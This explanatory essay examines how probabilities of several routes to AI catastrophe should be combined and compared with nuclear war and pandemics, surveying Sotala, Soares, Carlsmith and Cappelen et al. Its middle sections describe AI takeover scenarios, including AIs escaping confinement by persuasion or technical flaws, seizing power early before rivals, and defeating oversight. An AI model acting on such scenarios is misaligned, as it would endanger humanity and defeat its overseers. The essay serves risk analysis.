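# Many uncertain routes to AI catastrophe, weighed against nuclear war and pandemics

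## What is being added up: routes, arguments and probabilities

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster in several ways, and people who study the subject disagree about which deserves the most worry. Some expect a system to develop goals its makers never intended and seize power. Others fear that terrorists will use an obedient system to design a pathogen, or that states will go to war over who gets the technology first. No AI catastrophe on that scale has happened, whereas there have been many plagues, and nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945. Anyone deciding where to put money or political effort therefore has to weigh several unprecedented dangers against ones that have already caused disasters.

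Suppose that AI could lead to catastrophe by five routes, or distinct causal paths, and that each has a 4% chance of doing so this century. Suppose also that we are comparing these routes with a single danger that has a historical record, such as nuclear war. One person adds up the five chances, gets about 20%, and concludes that AI should come first. Another sees five guesses and doubts that combining them makes them any more reliable. The 4% figure is invented to illustrate the question of how such estimates may be used.

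The best-known public comparison of these dangers is the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, its director Dan Hendrycks recalled that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19. He also referred to "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", as quoted in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023).

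Researchers have repeatedly used the sentence as a survey question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But the sentence gives no probability or number of routes, and "alongside" doesn't specify which danger should come first, so people can sign it or agree with it in a poll for quite different reasons.

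### Two sizes of catastrophe

The sentence also pairs extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear wars of unspecified size. Most pandemics come nowhere near ending humanity, so a fair comparison needs two terms. A global catastrophe kills or gravely harms a large share of humanity, but humanity may still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

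Writers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sets the minimum at ten million deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. The Black Death meets both thresholds, since Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put its toll at 200 million. It was not an existential catastrophe, though, because humanity recovered.

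Permanence distinguishes existential catastrophes from other catastrophes. Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where a risk is existential if it threatens premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that extinction alone would be too narrow a test. Her examples include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Nuclear war and pandemics can therefore be existential catastrophes, as AI can. An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to involve mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent disempowerment as an endpoint alongside extinction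 and irreversible collapse. In that case people might live on, even in comfort, but with no realistic means of regaining a say in where civilisation goes.

American law defines existential risk differently, as only the potential for human extinction. The statute, enacted in December 2022 and now in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The research organisation RAND (2024) produced the assessment that the statute called for, which examined AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change. Figures for "existential risk" in a philosopher's paper and a government report may therefore not be comparable, because the definitions may differ.

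This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a nuclear war big enough to count as a global catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that one such war in a hundred would leave civilisation unable to recover. The chance of an existential outcome from nuclear war is then 0.1%. Compared with an AI route that has a 4% chance of an existential outcome, nuclear war ranks higher if the analyst uses the 10% figure and far lower if the analyst uses the 0.1% figure. The same discount applies to AI. A 4% chance that somebody uses AI to start a terrible pandemic is not a 4% chance of extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish the further steps to a permanent loss.

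How much weight to give the last step is partly an ethical question. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the 99% war and the total one, because only the total one also destroys everything that might have come afterwards. Someone who agrees with Parfit will care mainly about existential probabilities. A historical record is of limited help in estimating these, because it can show how often global catastrophes occur but cannot include a human extinction, which would leave nobody to keep the record.

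### Which routes, and how many

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to AI catastrophe. Most of them involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.

- Takeover by misaligned AGI: a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, gathers power because power helps with nearly any goal, and ends up able to push humans aside.
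- Misuse of aligned AGI: the system does what it is told, and the person or group giving the orders uses it to dominate the world.
- Preventive war: a state attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Accumulation: many smaller AI-driven disruptions wear down institutions until they fail together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) adds that, by then, a modest shock could be enough to set off the collapse.
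- Gradual takeover by aligned AI: people hand over one decision after another to systems that each behave as intended, until no human can steer the whole.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead sort the risks into malicious use (AI-assisted bioterrorism is their leading case), a competitive race between companies or states, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and "rogue" systems that escape control. These are causes more than separate routes. A race that pushes a company to release an unsafe system makes a rogue system more likely, so anyone who adds up a separate probability for each category may count the same disaster twice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys further schemes, including one with six types of risk based on who is accountable and another that sorts dangers by timing and cause.

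The number of routes, then, depends partly on who draws up the list. Splitting a route carefully leaves the total unchanged, so this doesn't invalidate the exercise. If a misuse route with a 4% chance is split into misuse by states and misuse by terrorists, the chance that one or the other happens is still 4%, so the two new entries must divide that figure between them. An analyst who splits all five routes in two and assigns 4% to each of the ten nearly doubles the total without any new evidence.

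### Routes are events and arguments are evidence

The phrase "there are many reasons to fear AI" can mean either that disaster could come about in many ways or that many considerations support the belief that it will come, and people shift between these meanings.

Routes to a disaster and pieces of evidence for it have to be combined differently. A house can burn down because of bad wiring, a gas leak or an arsonist. These are separate routes, so an owner who repairs the wiring still has to think about the gas. If three neighbours phone to say they smell smoke, their calls are evidence about a single fire. How strong that evidence is depends on whether each neighbour noticed the smoke or one of them told the other two, and on how often they phone when nothing is burning, which the likelihood ratio takes into account.

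Routes also need to be separated from arguments with AI, but this takes more care because the routes are themselves conjectures and people have little besides arguments to go on. On its wiki, the research group AI Impacts describes an extinction scenario in numbered steps, then separately lists the arguments people make for it. In the scenario it calls the most discussed, AI systems that have goals and outperform humans at strategy gain control and bring about a future humans would not want. One argument for this scenario is that developers may be unable to specify goals precisely. Another is that power is useful for almost any goal. Both arguments support the same takeover route, so three more like them would at most be a reason to raise its probability from 4% to something higher, not to count three more routes. If one of the arguments turns out to be bad, the route still has whatever support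 the others give it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make both types of claim. Their claim about the arguments is that their five hypotheses rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject another. They also make a claim about the events, calling the risks independent and inferring that having several of them raises the chance of catastrophe. The two claims need separate support, because a preventive war and a takeover by a misaligned system could have quite different arguments behind them and still tend to occur in the same circumstances, such as a hurried arms race.

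### The arithmetic of "or"

Probability theory gives the combined probability of several routes, or at least sets limits on it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a disjunctive model, the disaster happens if any one of several conditions holds, so it is at least as probable as the most probable condition. In a conjunctive model, it happens only if all of them hold, so it is at most as probable as the least probable one. Real disasters mix the two. A single route with a 4% probability may consist of two steps that both have to happen. If each has a 20% chance and neither affects the other, the probability of both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

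The upper limit for "or" is the plain sum. For two routes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction is there because addition counts the overlap twice. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, gives a case of overlap: an AI that has slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful at a stroke, and so travel down two of his scenarios at once. If the routes can never occur together, there is nothing to subtract and the total equals the sum. If they always occur together, the total is no bigger than a single one of them. For any number of routes,

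largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities,

with the upper limit capped at 100%.

Between these limits lies the case of independence, where learning that one route has happened does not change the probability of the others. Here it is easier to work out the chance of escape. Each route fails to occur with probability 0.96, and all five fail with probability 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, which is about 0.815. The chance that at least one occurs is the remainder, 18.5%. In general,

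P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

| How the five routes are related | Total at 4% each | Total at 0.4% each |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 20% | 2% |
| They are independent | 18.5% | 1.98% |
| They always coincide | 4% | 0.4% |

The gap between the top two rows is small because improbable events seldom coincide by chance. Of the 18.5%, about 17 points come from cases where exactly one route occurs, and only 1.5 from cases where two or more do. The large drop is in the bottom row, so how much the routes share causes matters far more than whether they are mutually exclusive.

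The right-hand column shows that the combined probability of five routes is at most five times the largest single probability. Someone who gives each route a 0.4% chance can therefore reach a total of at most 2%, however the routes are related. Negligible probabilities can't add up to a large one unless the list of routes is very long.

The figures can also be added only if they all refer to the same outcome over the same period, and "4%" means the same thing in each. If 4% is the chance that humanity dies out by that route and no other, the five outcomes are mutually exclusive and the total is exactly 20%. If it is the chance that the route would cause extinction if nothing else did so first, the outcomes can overlap and the total is lower. Published estimates do not always make clear which meaning applies.

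### Four positions on the same sum

People in the debate disagree about which inputs to use in this calculation and whether it is the right one to do, but hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic itself.

Some writers, including Sotala and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see the number of routes as the problem, because humanity has to avoid every one of them. Others think catastrophe depends on several conditions all being met. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, models catastrophe from power-seeking AI with six such conditions, and each one added can only lower the total probability. More sceptical writers object that the 4% figures express weak arguments, and that many weak arguments don't add up to a strong one. Some would put nuclear war and pandemics first whatever the AI total, because they think history shows that these dangers are real.

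## The view that many routes make disaster likely

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at making further improvements, and soon far exceeds human intelligence. In 2011, users of LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, argued over whether such an event could happen in any of several ways or would require several conditions to be met together. One user, lukeprog, had posted a draft paper comparing it to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about in many ways. The draft cited the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people underestimate how likely such events are. If an event could happen in any of seven independent ways, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of it happening would be 52%.

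*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* responded with the example of a shopping trip. Mary will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or needs a coffee machine, which makes the trip sound likely. But she will go only if she has money, needs something and finds the shop open, which makes it sound less likely. The post complained that the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept listing alternative reasons without stating the necessary conditions, above all the assumptions that people can build AGI and that AGI could improve itself explosively. Another post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, called the whole case "strongly conjunctive". One commenter thought this was a false dichotomy, because any mixture of "and" and "or" can be rewritten in either form.

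Mary's trip involves both forms. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 90% chance she has money, a 90% chance the shop is open, and an independent 30% chance that each of her three reasons applies. The probability that at least one reason applies is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the probability that she goes shopping is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.66, or about 53%. Twenty reasons would raise that to about 81%, the most that any number of reasons could give, because she would still need money and an open shop. Someone who believes in many routes to disaster therefore has to say what each route requires and how many ways each requirement could be met.

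### Sotala's options

Sotala addressed the standard story of AI catastrophe in posts from 2016 and a book chapter from 2018. In that story, a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent (far better than humans at practically everything), escapes and takes over the world. In his summary of the chapter, Sotala agrees with critics that such a detailed story is improbable, but argues that most of the details could change and the story would still end in disaster.

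Sotala begins with how much power the AI needs. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means enough of a lead for complete world domination. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe. More systems could reach this lower threshold, but scenarios that reach only this threshold add to the total existential risk only if something worse follows. Sotala suggests that it might, because coordination and planning would be harder in a badly damaged world, so the next AI to get out of control could do more harm.

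The lower bar matters because an AI might not wait until it was sure of winning. If two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, every month one spends preparing gives the other a chance to move first. An AI that estimates its chances of success at 5% today and 2% next year does best to act today, and its failed attempt could still kill millions. It might want only enough freedom to protect itself from stronger AIs, rather than control of the world.

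In the first of his 2016 posts, Sotala describes three ways an AI could gain power suddenly and one way AIs could gain it slowly.

- Hardware overhang: computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone has the right software. Whoever finds the software can then run thousands or millions of AIs at once.
- Speed explosion: an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and so designs the next generation in less time. This stays slow for as long as the factories need people.
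- Intelligence explosion: an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still.
- Gradual shift: firms replace workers with machines because machines are cheaper. The jobs left over are those that need adaptability, so the reward for building more general AI, and for handing control to it, keeps growing.

By 2018 he had added the idea of "crucial capabilities". An AI would not need to outdo humans at everything to do great damage if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. He points out that the leader of a nuclear power could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, so great damage doesn't require a superhuman mind. The idea also answers critics who call superintelligence a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions, since the AI only has to excel in the dangerous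 ones.

MIRI's 2023 post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applies the same reasoning to a single step, AI overtaking human scientists. An AI that can do science might overtake them through speed, mathematical ability or running on more computers, and any one of these advantages could be enough. AI could stay level with human scientists while society adapts only if none of these advantages were enough.

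An AI also needs freedom to act. It might escape by persuading someone to release it or by exploiting a technical flaw. Its owners might release it because competitors are doing so, because they are criminals or terrorists, because they think it has a moral right to freedom, because they are dying and have nothing to lose, or because they trust it. It might also control decisions while still confined. If an AI that officially only advises a company has never been wrong, few managers will risk their jobs by overruling it.

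Finally, there may be one AI or several. Multiplying the options in Sotala's summary table gives the number of scenarios:

| Question | Main options | With sub-options |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the AI's advantage? | 2 | 2 |
| Where does its capability come from? | 4 | 9 |
| How does it become free to act? | 3 | 9 |
| How many AIs are there? | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 48 | 324 |

Sotala works out only four of the combinations. One is the classic takeover, and another is what he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many systems with limited capabilities rebel early in case a rival takes over first, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Some of the other combinations may make little sense, and several could happen together.

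Having 324 scenarios makes disaster more likely than having one would, but not 324 times as likely. Suppose that disaster needs three steps, and that there is only one way of taking each step, with a 30% chance of working. The chance of disaster is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If there are instead three independent ways of taking each step, again at 30% each, each step succeeds with probability 66%, and all three succeed with probability 28%. The number of scenarios has grown from one to 27, and the risk has grown about tenfold. Anyone who judged the danger by the most familiar scenario alone would miss this increase. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern finds the same mistake in people who predict that a technology will fail. They imagine one sequence of steps, notice that one of the steps looks hard, and forget that there may be a way around it.

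### Routes with different causes

In all of Sotala's scenarios, an AI acts against people's interests. Hendrycks and colleagues also include disasters in which the AI does what somebody wants. They propose different remedies for their four categories, each of which has its own kind of cause.

| Category | Kind of cause | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
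| AI race | Structural: competition pushes everyone to take risks | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Audits, several layers of defence, information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the system | Research on how to control AIs |

The categories overlap, but they still support the view that there are many ways to fail, because preventing one cause of disaster can leave another in place. A perfectly obedient AI would not go rogue, but a cult could still tell it to design a plague. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world.

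The risk of malicious use also grows with the number of possible attackers, because it takes only one to cause a disaster. If a thousand groups each had an independent 0.1% chance of releasing an engineered pathogen, the chance of at least one release would be 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the risk is proportional to that number, which AI assistants could multiply many times. But the risk would grow in proportion only if the people AI enabled were as likely as today's specialists to want a pandemic and to succeed in causing one.

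Hendrycks and colleagues don't turn their list into a probability. They say that some of their catastrophes are mutually incompatible, and that they wrote the list to ask "what could go wrong?" before it does. They also call the risks serious but not insurmountable, so a person can believe in many routes without thinking that disaster is the likely outcome.

### Soares and the missing requirements

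Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI above 90% within our lifetimes. He leaves misuse out of the figure because he thinks a world able to solve misalignment could probably handle misuse too. Some readers had thought he expected a long run of unlikely events to end in catastrophe. He wrote the post to explain that it is survival that requires a long run of events, and he sorts its requirements into three groups.

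- A workable strategic situation. There has to be some way of using early AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer also needs time, which very likely means either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious. Governments must not wreck the attempt.
- Solved alignment, meaning that developers can make an AGI pursue the goals they intend. Researchers have to see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
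- A competent organisation. The team has to care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking or leaving with a breakaway group.

Survival requires the situation, the alignment and the organisation all to be in place, so ruin follows if any one is missing. If each had a 46% chance of being in place, independently of the others, all three would be in place just under 10% of the time. Someone can therefore reach Soares's figure while giving each requirement nearly even odds.

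Soares and Sotala both call the risk disjunctive, but in different senses. Sotala lists mechanisms that could cause a catastrophe, such as an escape or a release, and if none of them operates, there is no catastrophe. Soares lists requirements for avoiding ruin, and failing to meet any one of them is enough to cause it. He doesn't need to say what the AI would do or how, because he treats ruin as what happens unless people prevent it. A sceptic can answer Sotala by arguing that the mechanisms are improbable, but answering Soares requires showing that humanity can meet the requirements or could survive without meeting them. The argument that humanity could survive has some force, because Soares's list assumes that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity, whereas Carlsmith gives that step its own probability. If early systems turned out to be too weak to defeat humanity, people could fail at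 alignment and survive to try again.

Soares also raises an objection to his own argument. The requirements are correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, so multiplying their probabilities understates the chance of survival. In the extreme case, where meeting one requirement always means meeting all three, the chance of survival is 46% rather than 10%. He accepts this, and adds that no list of problems, however long, can lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

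Soares's confidence therefore comes less from the length of the list than from his low opinion of how well people would cope. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when, he says, the American federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also thinks that most alignment research doesn't try to engage with the lethal problems. The pandemic is a mixed example, since people also developed effective vaccines within a year. If Soares is wrong about competence, he would have to give up most of his 90% estimate, as he more or less says himself.

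MIRI's 2023 post makes a related concession, that the disjunctive argument does not conclusively establish a high P(doom), an informal term for someone's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The post gives the counterexample of NASA, which launches most of its rockets successfully although many things have to go right at once. A launch with a hundred independent requirements, each met 99.9% of the time, succeeds about 90% of the time. With only three requirements, each met 46% of the time, it would succeed about 10% of the time. The number of requirements is therefore a poor guide to the risk without an estimate of how hard each one is to meet.

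### Endpoints and paths

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book divides predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". Quirk's review of it, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of its examples. Nobody can predict which numbers you will choose for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. Similarly, an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can trace its molecules.

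The middle of the book tells a detailed story of an AI takeover. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, says that the story is not a prediction. Each turn in the plot may be plausible, but a few of them together make that exact plot very unlikely. The outcome can still be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely stories about superintelligence, and 950 of them end in extinction. Each story has only a 0.1% chance of coming true, but the chance of extinction is 95%.

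The conclusion then depends on the 950. We know from physics that nearly every arrangement of the molecules leaves the ice melted, and we can calculate the odds of winning a lottery from its rules. Nobody has a comparable count of futures with superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument that covers almost all of the paths at once.

MIRI's post argues that the paths lead to the same outcome because nearly any plan for achieving something extremely difficult works better if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. Humans are made of usable matter, depend on air, water and sunlight that the AI could use for something else, and might build a rival AI. So almost any sufficiently powerful system with goals nobody intended would have reason to get rid of us, whichever company built it and however it got loose. If this is right, the paths do lead to the same outcome.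 But the prediction then rests on this one argument, however many paths there are, and a reader who rejects it has no reason to expect the paths to end in the same place.

Quirk is partly such a reader. He accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but doubts that it would certainly choose to, and thinks the physics comparison suggests more certainty than the argument supports. He still would not build one, whether the chance of disaster was 10%, 50% or 90%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds that the book's argument depends on open premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nothing could count against the argument.

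Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander also disagree about how uncertainty should affect the estimate. Yudkowsky says that being unsure about AI doesn't justify assuming even odds of survival, just as being unsure about the lottery doesn't justify assuming even odds of winning. In an exchange that MIRI's post reprints, he also compares building such an AI to launching a rocket without really knowing how rockets work. Englander replies that we may be unsure whether a rocket is the right comparison. He argues that other informed people use models that imply much less risk, and that giving those models some weight should lower the estimate. Yudkowsky answers that every hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulty, so their existence isn't evidence either way.

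That is a fair answer to optimists who have no model behind their optimism, but Englander seems to be right about people who have a worked-out rival model. Someone who is 70% sure of a model that gives a 95% chance of ruin, and who gives the other 30% to a model that gives a 10% chance, should put the overall chance of ruin at about 70%, which is still alarming but far from an easy call.

### A list of stories is not a probability

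A writer can come up with hundreds of scenarios for any event without making it more likely. Varying the landing site, weapon, motive and number of ships, for example, produces hundreds of alien invasion scenarios, but an invasion is no more likely than before. The same objection could be made to Sotala's 324 combinations.

His side replies that the list was meant to stop people from inferring safety when one scenario is refuted, not to supply the probability. Sotala wrote in 2016 that blocking a single pathway is not enough. Quirk notes that readers easily get stuck on the implausibility of one scenario and forget that only one of many has to happen. If five independent routes each have a 4% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 18.5%. Showing that one of them is impossible is useful, but it only lowers the total to 15.1%.

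The reply also means that an optimist who puts the combined risk of the five routes below 1% has to justify an average of less than 0.2% per route. Showing that an AI could not escape from a secure laboratory does not justify that figure for a terrorist's pathogen, or for a company that releases its AI on purpose.

Dismissing an alien invasion also requires a reason to doubt every version of it, but we don't notice this because one observation, that there is no sign of aliens anywhere near us, makes them all improbable. A critic who wants to dismiss the list of AI routes as quickly needs a fact that makes all of those routes improbable. Without one, the critic has to go through them one at a time.

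## The view that disaster requires a chain of failures

On this view, each route to AI catastrophe, taken on its own, requires several steps. For example, a misaligned system can take over only if somebody builds it, somebody releases it and nobody stops it. One way to estimate the risk is to give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The result can be small even if no single step looks unlikely.

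### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2021, when he was a senior research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), covers one route, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. This route ends in existential catastrophe only if six premises are all true.

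1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what having power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look good enough to use anyway.
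4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and do great damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

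The total is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of each premise. If six equal probabilities multiply to 5%, each is about 61%. If they multiply to 10%, each is about 68%, so an extra seven points per premise doubles the risk. For a total of 90%, each would have to be above 98%. A sceptic needs to strongly doubt only one premise. Someone who sees a 2% chance that power-seeking could ever grow to the scale of the fifth premise can't put the total above 2%, even if the other five premises are certain.

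Carlsmith's report puts less emphasis than some earlier work on a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, on AI that improves itself, and on one actor coming to dominate the world. Requiring any of these would have added a link to the argument and lowered the total probability. The report also says that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, so its 5% is the probability of one route, like each 4% in the earlier example. Estimating the total risk from AI means combining it with the probabilities of the other routes.

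### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive. They take the case for doom to have two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Each premise could fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories".

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
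- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Being "destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI governs but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. The results cover a few thousand years, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

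Cappelen and colleagues compare the model to four coin tosses, where each coin may be biased. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the game is over. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second coin, and so on. Only four tails in a row mean destruction. In symbols, with T, C, A and O for the four stories,

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given neither T nor C) × P(not O, given none of the others).

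The word "given" means that the estimator has to judge oversight's chance of success not in general but in a world where there is no scientific barrier, no ban has held and alignment has failed, because only in that world does oversight matter.

The table gives the results for five imaginary estimators. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
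|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Both the preprint and the published paper mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the strong optimist and 34.4% for the pessimist, a factor of about three. The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and reports a range of roughly 24% to 81% for doom. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

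The model's results vary too widely to settle how large the risk is. Cappelen and colleagues use it to argue for the more modest claim that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will occur, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, you have to believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed more than 75% of the time. An optimist can believe all this, but has to defend each story separately.

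Cappelen and colleagues think such confidence is hard to defend. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but they doubt it would do so for millennia, and millions of AIs no smarter than people could still be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled its weapons. A ban would have to hold everywhere, even though every country would have a reason to break it. They also argue against relying on oversight, because most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks build up. They accept that better AI may bring better safety tools, but expect danger to outpace safety from time to time.

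The argument about oversight depends heavily on the length of the period considered. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at some point is about 95% over 3,000 years but only about 7% over 75 years. A reader who cares mainly about this century could accept everything Cappelen and colleagues say about fallible supervisors and still think oversight will probably work for long enough.

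### What the replies change

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies, along with a response from the authors. Most of the replies question one of the inputs or the claim that any one story is enough. A useful way to judge them is by how they would change the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflict between AI and humanity need not end in destruction. States seek power and have goals that conflict with their neighbours' goals, but that alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. An agent that wants some power also need not want ever more of it. A father needs some resources to look after his children, for example, but gathering more isn't always in his interest. Svarc says that an argument from power-seeking to doom would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI does best by pursuing power even if this destroys humanity,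 and that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown this.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that states keep the peace partly because they can hurt each other, whereas humans may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. They add that they never claimed alignment was extremely improbable. If Svarc's points persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the probability of doom would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. But Svarc makes no specific claims about what future AI systems will want, and a gap in the case against alignment isn't evidence for the 90% estimate.

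Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that a ban could come about if rapid automation caused enough social unrest to turn voters against further AI research. Cappelen and colleagues reply that unrest over machines has usually led to delays rather than permanent bans, as with the Luddites. They also doubt that unrest in Europe would stop work in the United States or China. This seems a strong objection, since the model requires a ban that holds everywhere.

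The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives without a plateau, without alignment, and without people detecting and disabling the misaligned ones. Adding a fifth story with even a 20% chance of success would lower the probability of doom from 6.25% to 5%. Dung therefore says that survival stories give an upper bound on that probability. Arguments for particular disasters, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower bound because they leave out other disasters.

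Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare this to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a babysitter cancelling. You may miss some, but if the friend does stay away, it will probably be for a reason on the list. We can trust that list because we have been to many parties, but nobody has watched a civilisation survive superhuman AI, so there is less reason to trust a list of ways it could happen.

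Dung also suggests using the two bounds to check each other. For example, Carlsmith's revised estimate for one route up to 2070, which serves as a lower bound, is more than 10%. The upper bound is the moderate optimist's estimate of 6.25% for all the ways powerful AI could destroy humanity over thousands of years. A lower bound can't be higher than an upper bound, so anyone who accepts both estimates should revise one, unless the two definitions of catastrophe differ enough to explain the gap. They do differ somewhat, because the survival model does not count a mere loss of political control.

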